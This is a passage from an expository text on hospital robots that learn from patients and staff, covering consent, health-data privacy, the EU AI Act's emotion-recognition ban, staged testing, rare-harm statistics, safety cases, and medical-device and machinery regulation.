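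The reply is weakest when recordings leave the hospital. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) examines how the performance of a learning system varies over time and between sites. Copies of one robot on ten wards would gradually come to behave differently. Manufacturers can prevent this by pooling the data, but pooling can hurt the patients who supplied some of it. Suppose the robot on a ward for frail patients has learned to pass people at 1.2 metres, and the robots on nine other wards pass at 0.5 metres. If the manufacturer retrains all ten on equal amounts of data from each ward, minimising squared error, they will pass at 0.57 metres. The frail patients will then have helped to train a robot that treats them worse than before. Sparrow and colleagues think it very hard to justify asking people to take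 part in research on those terms.

Classifying the robot's learning as research would be less of a burden than it sounds. An ethics committee can waive consent where the risk is low, accept spoken consent, or treat a patient's agreement to the robot as agreement to its learning. It could review a list of greetings once and let the robot choose among them. The classification is still disputed, and the journal that published the argument printed several replies in October 2024, including *Adaptive Machine Learning as Research*.

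### Four people in front of the robot

A sedated patient can neither consent nor react. If the learning counts as research, the hospital needs to get consent before sedation, which is possible before a planned operation but not after a road accident. If it counts as quality improvement, the robot could vary its behaviour at the bedside without anyone's consent. In either case the robot would learn nothing useful, because the patient is equally quiet whatever it does. The hospital could therefore freeze the robot's policy and switch off recording without losing useful data.

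A child can refuse the robot without understanding what data it collects. UMass Memorial Health presents the robot Robin as a rare chance for children to have control, because they decide whether to play and when to stop. That is valuable, but they still have no say over what happens to any data afterwards. Research normally needs a parent's permission and the agreement of a child old enough to give it.

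Hospitals can run such experiments. Boston Children's Hospital reports that researchers in its trial of the robotic bear Huggable approached 68 children aged 3 to 10 and randomly assigned 54 to the robot, a plush bear or a tablet. They filmed every session, and the children wore a sensor bracelet. But children who drop out before such a study, here about a fifth, leave no data for a robot to learn from. If they tend to be the most frightened, the robot learns mostly from children who were going to like it.

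A person with dementia may agree in the morning and have forgotten by the afternoon. A relative or legal representative usually has to decide whether the person takes part in research, and the robot should still leave if the person becomes distressed, even if consent has been given. The exception for learning that serves one patient is most useful here, because care may last for years and the person may not be able to tell new staff what helps. The exception requires the hospital to prevent what the robot learns about one patient from changing how it behaves with the next.

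A visitor passing the camera isn't receiving care, so it makes little sense to say the robot is improving his care. But if the robot varies how closely it passes people and records whether he flinches, he is part of the experiment. A university ethics committee approved the mall study, and people who objected could have themselves removed from the video. A hospital visitor hurrying to his mother's bedside probably won't read a notice offering this option.

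Deleting recordings of everyone who hasn't agreed is hard. If the robot identifies people by face, it has to analyse the visitor's face to work out that he isn't one of the patients who consented. It would be simpler to record only in the rooms of patients who have agreed, and to tell anyone who comes in that the robot is recording.

### Recordings and Robin's data

A video of someone in bed on a cancer ward reveals a good deal about their health. European data protection law treats health information as a special category, which a hospital may use only on listed grounds, such as explicit consent or the provision of care. It is hard to argue that training a company's next product counts as providing care.

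In the United States, the main law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which, as Sparrow and colleagues note, allows researchers to use de-identified patient data without the patient's authorisation. Under the simpler of its two methods of de-identification, the hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including full-face photographs and voice prints. A robot that learns from faces and voices would lose much of its training data. Software could instead turn each face into a few measurements and discard the picture, although Sparrow and colleagues expect what counts as de-identified to vary between systems.

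HIPAA also lets a hospital use identifiable records for its own quality improvement without patients' authorisation, as long as the main purpose isn't to produce generalisable knowledge. The disputed line between research and quality improvement therefore affects privacy as well as consent.

The public statements about Robin show how hard it is to tell from outside what a robot collects. On an undated page that was online by April 2024, UMass Memorial's child life manager said that "nothing is recorded" and that the hospital had checked with its IT and compliance staff. In September 2025, at least 17 months later, Expper's chief executive said that each interaction supplies more data, as Golden reported. He said that the company complies with HIPAA.

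These statements don't necessarily conflict. The chief executive may have been describing other facilities, or UMass Memorial's practice may have changed. "Recorded" may also refer only to video, while the company's data could be a log of the buttons its operators pressed. Robin can detect a child's expression from its camera feed without storing the image. Both sides can also be right about HIPAA, which restricts what hospitals and their contractors do with health information but doesn't forbid collecting it.

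Some information seems to last between visits, however. Golden describes a six-year-old with leukaemia who met Robin in a corridor at UMass Memorial in June 2025. They had met only once, several days earlier, but Robin greeted him by name and said it had been a while. His mother was touched that it remembered him. The robot, an operator or a member of staff must have kept his name or supplied it again. This could be as innocent as a note on a clipboard, but a parent who had read that nothing was recorded might be surprised.

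Nursing homes also use Robin to play memory games with people who have dementia. If the company's data include those sessions, some of the people providing data can't understand that they are doing so.

### Reading nurses' faces and patients' faces

A robot that learns from people's expressions usually has to infer what they feel. In the European Union, the law on this depends on where the person is and why they are there. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A hospital is a workplace for its nurses but not for its patients. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

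The ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, which includes faces, voices, posture and movement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* do not count observing that someone is smiling as emotion recognition, but they do count concluding that the person is happy. Pain and tiredness count as physical states, so the definition covers software designed to detect fear in a patient's face but not software designed to detect pain. A robot that only counted nurses' smiles might escape the ban, but the system would be inferring an emotion if its engineers treated each smile as a sign that the nurse was pleased.

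Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not track its employees' anger by voice, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers' anger. Patients are in roughly the same position as the customers, and the guidelines place care robots in the medical field outside the ban. The Commission accepts that such systems can't completely avoid reading the emotions of nearby staff. The hospital must have safeguards against screening employees and remains responsible for making sure the system doesn't harm them.

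So a robot is allowed to look for fear in a child's face while a nurse stands in the background, but it probably isn't allowed to use the nurse's irritation as a reward signal, because reading her emotions would then be intentional.

The medical exception is unlikely to cover the project. The Commission interprets the exception narrowly, limits therapeutic uses to approved medical devices, and excludes general monitoring of stress or well-being. Even a hospital that qualified couldn't use the data for any other purpose, which would seem to rule out using them to train the robot's social behavior. The safety exception covers only threats to life and health. Calling the project a trial wouldn't exempt it either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, widens the scope for testing high-risk systems in real conditions but leaves the bans in place during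 tests.

The guidelines aren't binding, and lawyers disagree about how far the ban reaches. The Commission reads it as covering intentions as well as emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reads it more narrowly, because the article mentions only emotions. The difference could affect even a delivery robot that uses a nurse's posture to predict where she is about to walk. A regulator seems unlikely to object, since the prediction helps the robot avoid hitting her, but under the Commission's reading the hospital might have to rely on the safety exception.

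Many children's hospitals have a school. If the school counts as an educational institution, a robot might break the law by reading a child's boredom during a lesson, even if it could legally do so at the bedside.

Patients have less protection than staff. The workplace ban exists because of the imbalance of power between employers and workers, yet a patient in bed depends on the hospital at least as much as a nurse does. The Act classes emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools as high-risk. According to the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 changes, lawmakers postponed the duties for such uses by 16 months, to December 2027. The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities already apply, and could cover a robot that exploited a child's loneliness.

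Since 2 August 2026, hospitals have also had to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition, according to the European Commission, but a notice doesn't help sedated patients, who can't read it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, a law firm's summary, warns that giving notice doesn't make an otherwise unlawful use lawful.

A hospital that wants its robot to learn from nurses can ask them to press a button when the robot gets in their way. The ban doesn't cover this, because the system isn't inferring emotions from biometric data.

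## What must be shown before a learned policy is used near patients

When a nurse presses a feedback button because the robot is in her way, the engineers get a training label, but the robot may keep going. She also needs a button that stops it, and before the robot is allowed on the ward, somebody has to decide that it is fit to be there.

### Oversight needs evidence, authority and time

Oversight means named people have the evidence, the authority and the time to refuse a robot, limit what it does or stop it. A nurse who sees a robot heading for an isolation room but isn't allowed to interrupt it lacks authority. A hospital committee that has seen only the manufacturer's demonstration lacks evidence. The PhD student who supervised the school robot in Plymouth had authority and could see the game, but she sometimes lacked time because the robot's suggestions came too fast for her to judge.

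A person responsible for several robots has less time for each. Suppose a remote operator oversees ten robots, and each needs her attention 5% of the time. If these needs arise independently, two or more robots will need her at once about 9% of the time. With 20 robots, this rises to 26%. The needs probably won't be independent, because an alarm on one ward can disrupt every robot there.

European law covers part of this. For high-risk systems, Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) contrasts this with the Act's general duty on AI literacy, which lawmakers relaxed in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any level of it, and neither duty explicitly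 covers time.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, comes closer. Its ergonomic principles, which the website Certifico reprints, include avoiding a work rate set by the machine and "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A job watching a robot all morning in case it makes a mistake would go against the second principle.

### From simulator to ward in five stages

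A hospital can release a robot in stages, so that each stage produces evidence for the next. The table shows how this might work for a robot that brings drinks and asks patients about pain. The numbers are only examples.

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | What sends the robot back |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of varied visits and every listed emergency, with no breach of a fixed safety limit | A breach of a limit |
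| Mock ward | 300 visits to people acting as patients, with no dangerous contact or advice | Behaviour that the simulation did not predict |
| Suggestions that staff approve | 1,000 suggestions, nearly all of them sound, with staff refusing deliberate errors | A suggestion that could have caused serious harm |
| Supervised action | 3,000 visits with a supervisor nearby and very few interventions | An injury, or an intervention that prevented one |
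| Limited autonomy | Continuing audits on one ward, for listed tasks and patients | An injury, a run of near misses or a policy update |

Mathias Unberath's team at Johns Hopkins University has tried the first two stages with a humanoid robot that clears away bottles and other objects after an operation. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) describes how researchers used recordings of a real operating room to make a three-dimensional copy. They tried variations of the task in software, then ran a selected version on a physical robot in a mock operating room. The physical test can reveal where the simulation was wrong.

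Neither stage shows how the robot will perform in a working hospital. According to the article, a hospital would also need evidence from different shifts, rooms and staff, and evidence of what happens when the robot gets stuck or meets an object it has never seen. On a ward, the mock visits should also include cleaning the robot between rooms. Buele and colleagues list infection control, staff training and fitting the robot into existing routines among the conditions for using social robots with children. Staff can practise all of these before any child is present.

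In the third stage, the robot waits at the door and proposes an action, such as knocking or coming back later. Nurses can approve choices like these, but not steering commands that change ten times a second, so this stage tests only part of the policy. Nurses may also approve suggestions carelessly. Clinicians in the simulated labour ward accepted about 13% of deliberately bad suggestions. A hospital could mix in bad suggestions that the robot won't carry out even if approved. If nurses approve many of these, their approval of the other suggestions is weak evidence that those are good.

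Supervision makes the fourth stage safer but its results harder to interpret. Suppose the supervisor steps in during 12 of 3,000 visits and nobody gets hurt. That is a good record for the robot and the supervisor together. To judge the robot alone, reviewers have to ask what would have happened in those 12 visits without the supervisor. If they can't tell, they should count all 12 as possible harms, which means the robot alone could cause harm in as many as 1 in 250 visits.

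How far back in testing the robot goes after a failure should depend on the cause. If it hit a walking frame because its sensor scans at only one height, it needs a new sensor and another round in the mock ward. If a nurse had to step in because nobody had updated the robot's task list to show that a patient was fasting, the hospital has to fix how it updates the list, since more simulation won't help.

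### The arithmetic of rare harm

The mock ward and the supervised visits can rule out only fairly common harms. Suppose each encounter causes harm with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n encounters all pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 300 harmless visits, the robot could still be harming up to 1 patient in 100. After 3,000, it could still be harming up to 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 harmless visits, which is about 16 years for one robot making 50 visits a day, or 200 days for 30 robots.

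One harmful encounter raises the requirement from 300,000 encounters to about 474,000. Even a robot with a true harm rate of 1 in a million, ten times better than the target, has a 26% chance of harming somebody within 300,000 encounters.

The bound also depends on the encounters being independent, and on a ward they often aren't. If each patient meets the robot ten times and is either safe with it every time or at risk every time, 300,000 encounters provide only as much evidence as 30,000 patients, and the bound rises to 1 in 10,000. The bound is even weaker for small groups. If 2% of encounters are with delirious patients, the bound for them is 1 in 2,000.

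An encounter also counts as harmless if nobody noticed any harm. Staff will hear about nearly every collision, but they might connect only one missed symptom in ten with the robot's visit. The same 300,000 encounters would then show only that the robot causes this kind of harm less than once in 10,000 visits. A clean record therefore gives the least assurance about the psychological and clinical harms that robots have most trouble detecting.

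### What an update does to the record

The 300,000 encounters are evidence about the policy the robots were using at the time. If the maker retrains the policy every 90 days, 30 robots will complete 135,000 encounters with each version, enough to show a rate below 1 in 45,000. With online learning, the policy changes too often for any version to build up a record.

Engineers can reuse part of the old evidence by running the old and new policies on recorded visits and finding where they differ. Suppose the new policy acts differently in 1% of visits. To add less than 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate of harm, the new actions must cause harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those visits. Showing that takes about 3,000 trials of the changed behaviour without harm, some of which the hospital can stage in the mock ward.

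Testing a new policy on recordings of the old one is less reliable than it looks, because the recordings only cover situations that the old policy reached. If the new policy stops the robot a little further from the bed, for example, patients may lean out to reach their drinks, which the recordings won't show.

### Safety cases

Hospitals can't wait 16 years, so they have to combine testing with other reasons to think the robot is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers write them for railways and nuclear plants. For a hospital robot, the main claim might be that the robot won't injure patients on one orthopaedic ward during the day. Narrower claims support it, each with its own evidence and assumptions.

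Splitting up the claim can save an enormous amount of testing. If the policy and an independent stop each fail less than once in 1,000 times, about 3,000 tests of each can show it, whereas showing the combined rate of 1 in a million directly would take three million harmless encounters. (The confidence that both bounds hold is somewhat below 95%.)

The benefit is smaller if the two systems share a scanner. If 1 in 100 dangerous moves happens because that scanner has missed the patient, the combined failure rate could be about 1 in 100,000, ten times higher than without the shared scanner. Someone has to inspect the wiring and software for shared parts, because counting harmless visits would not reveal them.

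A serious weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found its safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for decades. People could easily make the same assumption about a hospital robot that has completed 100,000 visits without harm. Someone other than the maker should review the safety case and look for ways it could be wrong.

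### When a robot is a medical device

The legal rules depend more on what a robot's maker intends it to do than on how the robot learned. Under Article 2 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating a disease or injury. Regulators judge that intention from the label, instructions and advertising.

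In the United States, section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has a similar definition that also includes products meant to affect the structure or function of the body. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally does not regulate low-risk products that promote only general wellness, which can include stress management.

A maker can therefore keep a robot outside these rules by selling it as company for children, but claiming that the same robot treats an anxiety disorder would bring it under them. Buele and colleagues would instead consider a social robot a structured clinical tool when staff supervise it and use it for a stated therapeutic aim under a repeatable protocol. This definition depends on how the hospital uses the robot, not on what the maker intends, so a hospital could make a clinical tool out of a robot that nobody has certified as a medical device.

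### The AI Act's postponed duties

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet rules on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A medical robot is high-risk if its AI is either a safety component or itself the medical device, and a third party must assess the device. Most medical devices in the lowest risk class don't need third-party assessment.

The European Union's July 2026 amendment clarified that AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, but not if it serves only convenience or efficiency. A policy that steers a robot past unsteady patients is probably a safety component, and one that picks a greeting probably isn't. A maker might still argue that the fixed safety limits make the steering policy's failures harmless.

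The same amendment postponed the duties for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies against planning for another extension, because the new dates don't depend on when technical standards appear. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because other product laws already give equal protection.

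If a maker sells one unit of a robot before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This exemption gives makers a reason not to change existing models. It isn't clear whether retraining the policy counts as a significant change. If it does, a maker that retrains a robot to correct a fault could have to meet all the new duties. For systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, the exemption ends in August 2030.

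Before a medical robot goes on sale, its maker may test it in real conditions under Article 60 of the Act, as long as the test also follows medical-device law. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six. At 50 encounters a day, one robot would complete about 9,000 in six months, enough to show a rate of harm below 1 in 3,000.

### Machinery rules and robot standards

A delivery robot has no medical purpose, but it has motors and can knock someone over. As of December 2026, the 2006 Machinery Directive still applies to it. The new Machinery Regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), a manufacturer's white paper.

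Under the new regulation, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its makers must also allow for the psychological stress of interacting with it. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that a third party must assess, including safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A robot that learned online when to brake for people would fall into this category, but one that learned only how to greet them and had a conventional stop would not. It is less clear whether the category covers a policy that engineers trained and then froze.

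Under the July 2026 amendment, the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements, including incident reporting, to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, delivery robots with learned driving won't be subject to duties written specifically for high-risk AI. Each member state can decide whether to allow real-world tests of such machines under the amended Act.

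The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition of ISO 13482, the main safety standard for robots that work around the public, in 2014. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, and no announcement of its publication had appeared by December. The draft covers physical contact between people and robots but excludes medical applications. ISO's standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1 (2025), also excludes medical and healthcare robots. Makers of medical robots instead use IEC 60601, a family of standards for electrical medical equipment.

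The European rules apply roughly as follows:

| Robot | Medical device? | AI Act's high-risk duties | Machinery rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers linen and drinks | No | Not directly | Yes |
| Keeps children company | Not without a medical claim | From December 2027 if it reads emotions | Yes, if it has powered moving parts |
| Leads physiotherapy | Probably | From August 2028 if a third party must assess it | Yes, where they are more specific than the medical rules |
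| Answers questions about arthritis | Only if meant to guide care | From August 2028 if it is a device that a third party must assess | Only if it has powered moving parts |

A talking robot without motors, medical claims or emotion recognition is not covered by any of the three sets of rules. Since August 2026 its maker has had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but no one has to assess what the robot tells a patient with chest pain.

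### Approving changes in advance

Regulators have traditionally approved medical devices as fixed products, which suits a policy that doesn't change after approval. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can now approve certain changes in advance for devices that need its clearance or approval. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the planned changes, gives a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A change that follows the plan needs no new application.

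For the physiotherapy robot, a plan might allow retraining every three months on new recordings, but only to adjust the number of repetitions within limits that clinicians have set. Each new version would have to pass the same test cases, and the maker would restore the old version if patients reported more pain. A plan that set no limits on what the robot could learn would fail, because nobody could describe the changes or assess their risks in advance.

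The AI Act has a similar provision in Article 43(4). If a high-risk system keeps learning, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment don't require a second assessment.

These provisions don't restore the lost evidence about rare harm. A pre-approved update still starts with no encounters of its own, so a cautious plan would use each version under supervision in one ward before installing it on the other robots.

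### Who acts when a robot hurts somebody

Suppose a robot catches a drip line as it leaves a room and pulls the needle out of a patient's arm. The nurse looks after the patient and stops the robot. She shouldn't need a manager's permission to stop it, or have to work out whether the policy, a sensor or the room layout was to blame. She should only have to report what she saw. She should also report when a robot merely comes close to a drip line, because near misses are more common than injuries and therefore useful. If near misses occur once in 2,000 visits and injuries once in 100,000, then 10,000 visits will produce about five near misses and probably no injury.

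After an incident, the hospital takes the robot off the ward, keeps its recordings and notes which version of the policy it was using. The hospital should already have named the people responsible for oversight and given them time to do it. The investigation should cover the ward's routines as well as the robot, because it might find, for example, that the robot's rounds coincide with the busiest half-hour for drips.

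The maker has to find out whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. Thirty robots with the same policy share its faults, so the maker may need to stop them all. The maker should also have told the hospital who gave the demonstrations and which patients were missing from them. Rasmussen and colleagues note that people who use a robot can hardly assess biases in its training data.

If the robot is a medical device, the law sets deadlines for reporting serious harm. In the European Union, the maker has 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died or their health has unexpectedly and seriously worsened, and two if there is a serious threat to public health. In the United States, a hospital has ten working days to report a serious injury to the maker, or a death to both the maker and the FDA. The maker then generally has 30 days to report to the FDA, or five working days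 if it must act urgently to prevent serious harm. Losing a needle may not be serious enough to trigger any of these deadlines, so the hospital needs its own, lower threshold for reporting.

A regulator can see patterns that no single hospital can. Three hospitals may each report one torn drip line and treat it as an isolated accident, but the regulator can connect the reports. It can also order a withdrawal if the maker won't act.

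If a hospital gives a companion robot a new purpose that makes it high-risk, the hospital can become the provider under the AI Act and take on the maker's obligations. The original maker must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one. A hospital should check for such a statement before buying the robot.

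### Does heavy approval favour scripted robots?

All this testing and paperwork could push hospitals towards robots that serve patients worse. A robot that follows only rules its engineers wrote will usually fall outside the AI Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes simple programs of that kind. Its maker saves money and time even if the robot wakes patients, misreads closed curtains and leaves people thirsty. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues more generally that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mostly postponed this problem rather than fixing it. Buele and colleagues have a related worry that robots will be of limited value if only hospitals with specialised staff and proprietary equipment can use them.

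The rare-harm calculation strengthens the objection. Suppose a scripted robot harms one patient in 10,000 encounters and a learned robot harms one in 50,000. If the hospital requires 300,000 encounters without harm from the learned robot and nothing from the scripted one, the learned robot has about a 0.2% chance of passing. The hospital then keeps the scripted robot, which harms about 30 patients in the next 300,000 encounters, whereas the learned robot would have harmed about six.

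This is a good argument against testing only learned robots, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests, since nobody would know either rate without them. The studies so far provide little evidence that learned robots serve patients better, so a hospital can't assume they are safer, but it can put both kinds through the same stages and compare them. With the rates above, a trial would need roughly 150,000 encounters with each kind of robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Thirty robots, half of each kind, would need about 200 days, as long as the original test.

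The hospital can also base the amount of evidence it requires on what the robot is allowed to learn. If clinicians have approved every greeting on a list and a conventional controller drives the robot, a policy that chooses among the greetings needs little more than a check that patients don't mind. A policy that decides how close to pass an unsteady patient needs the full sequence of checks, and so does a hand-written script that makes the same decision.
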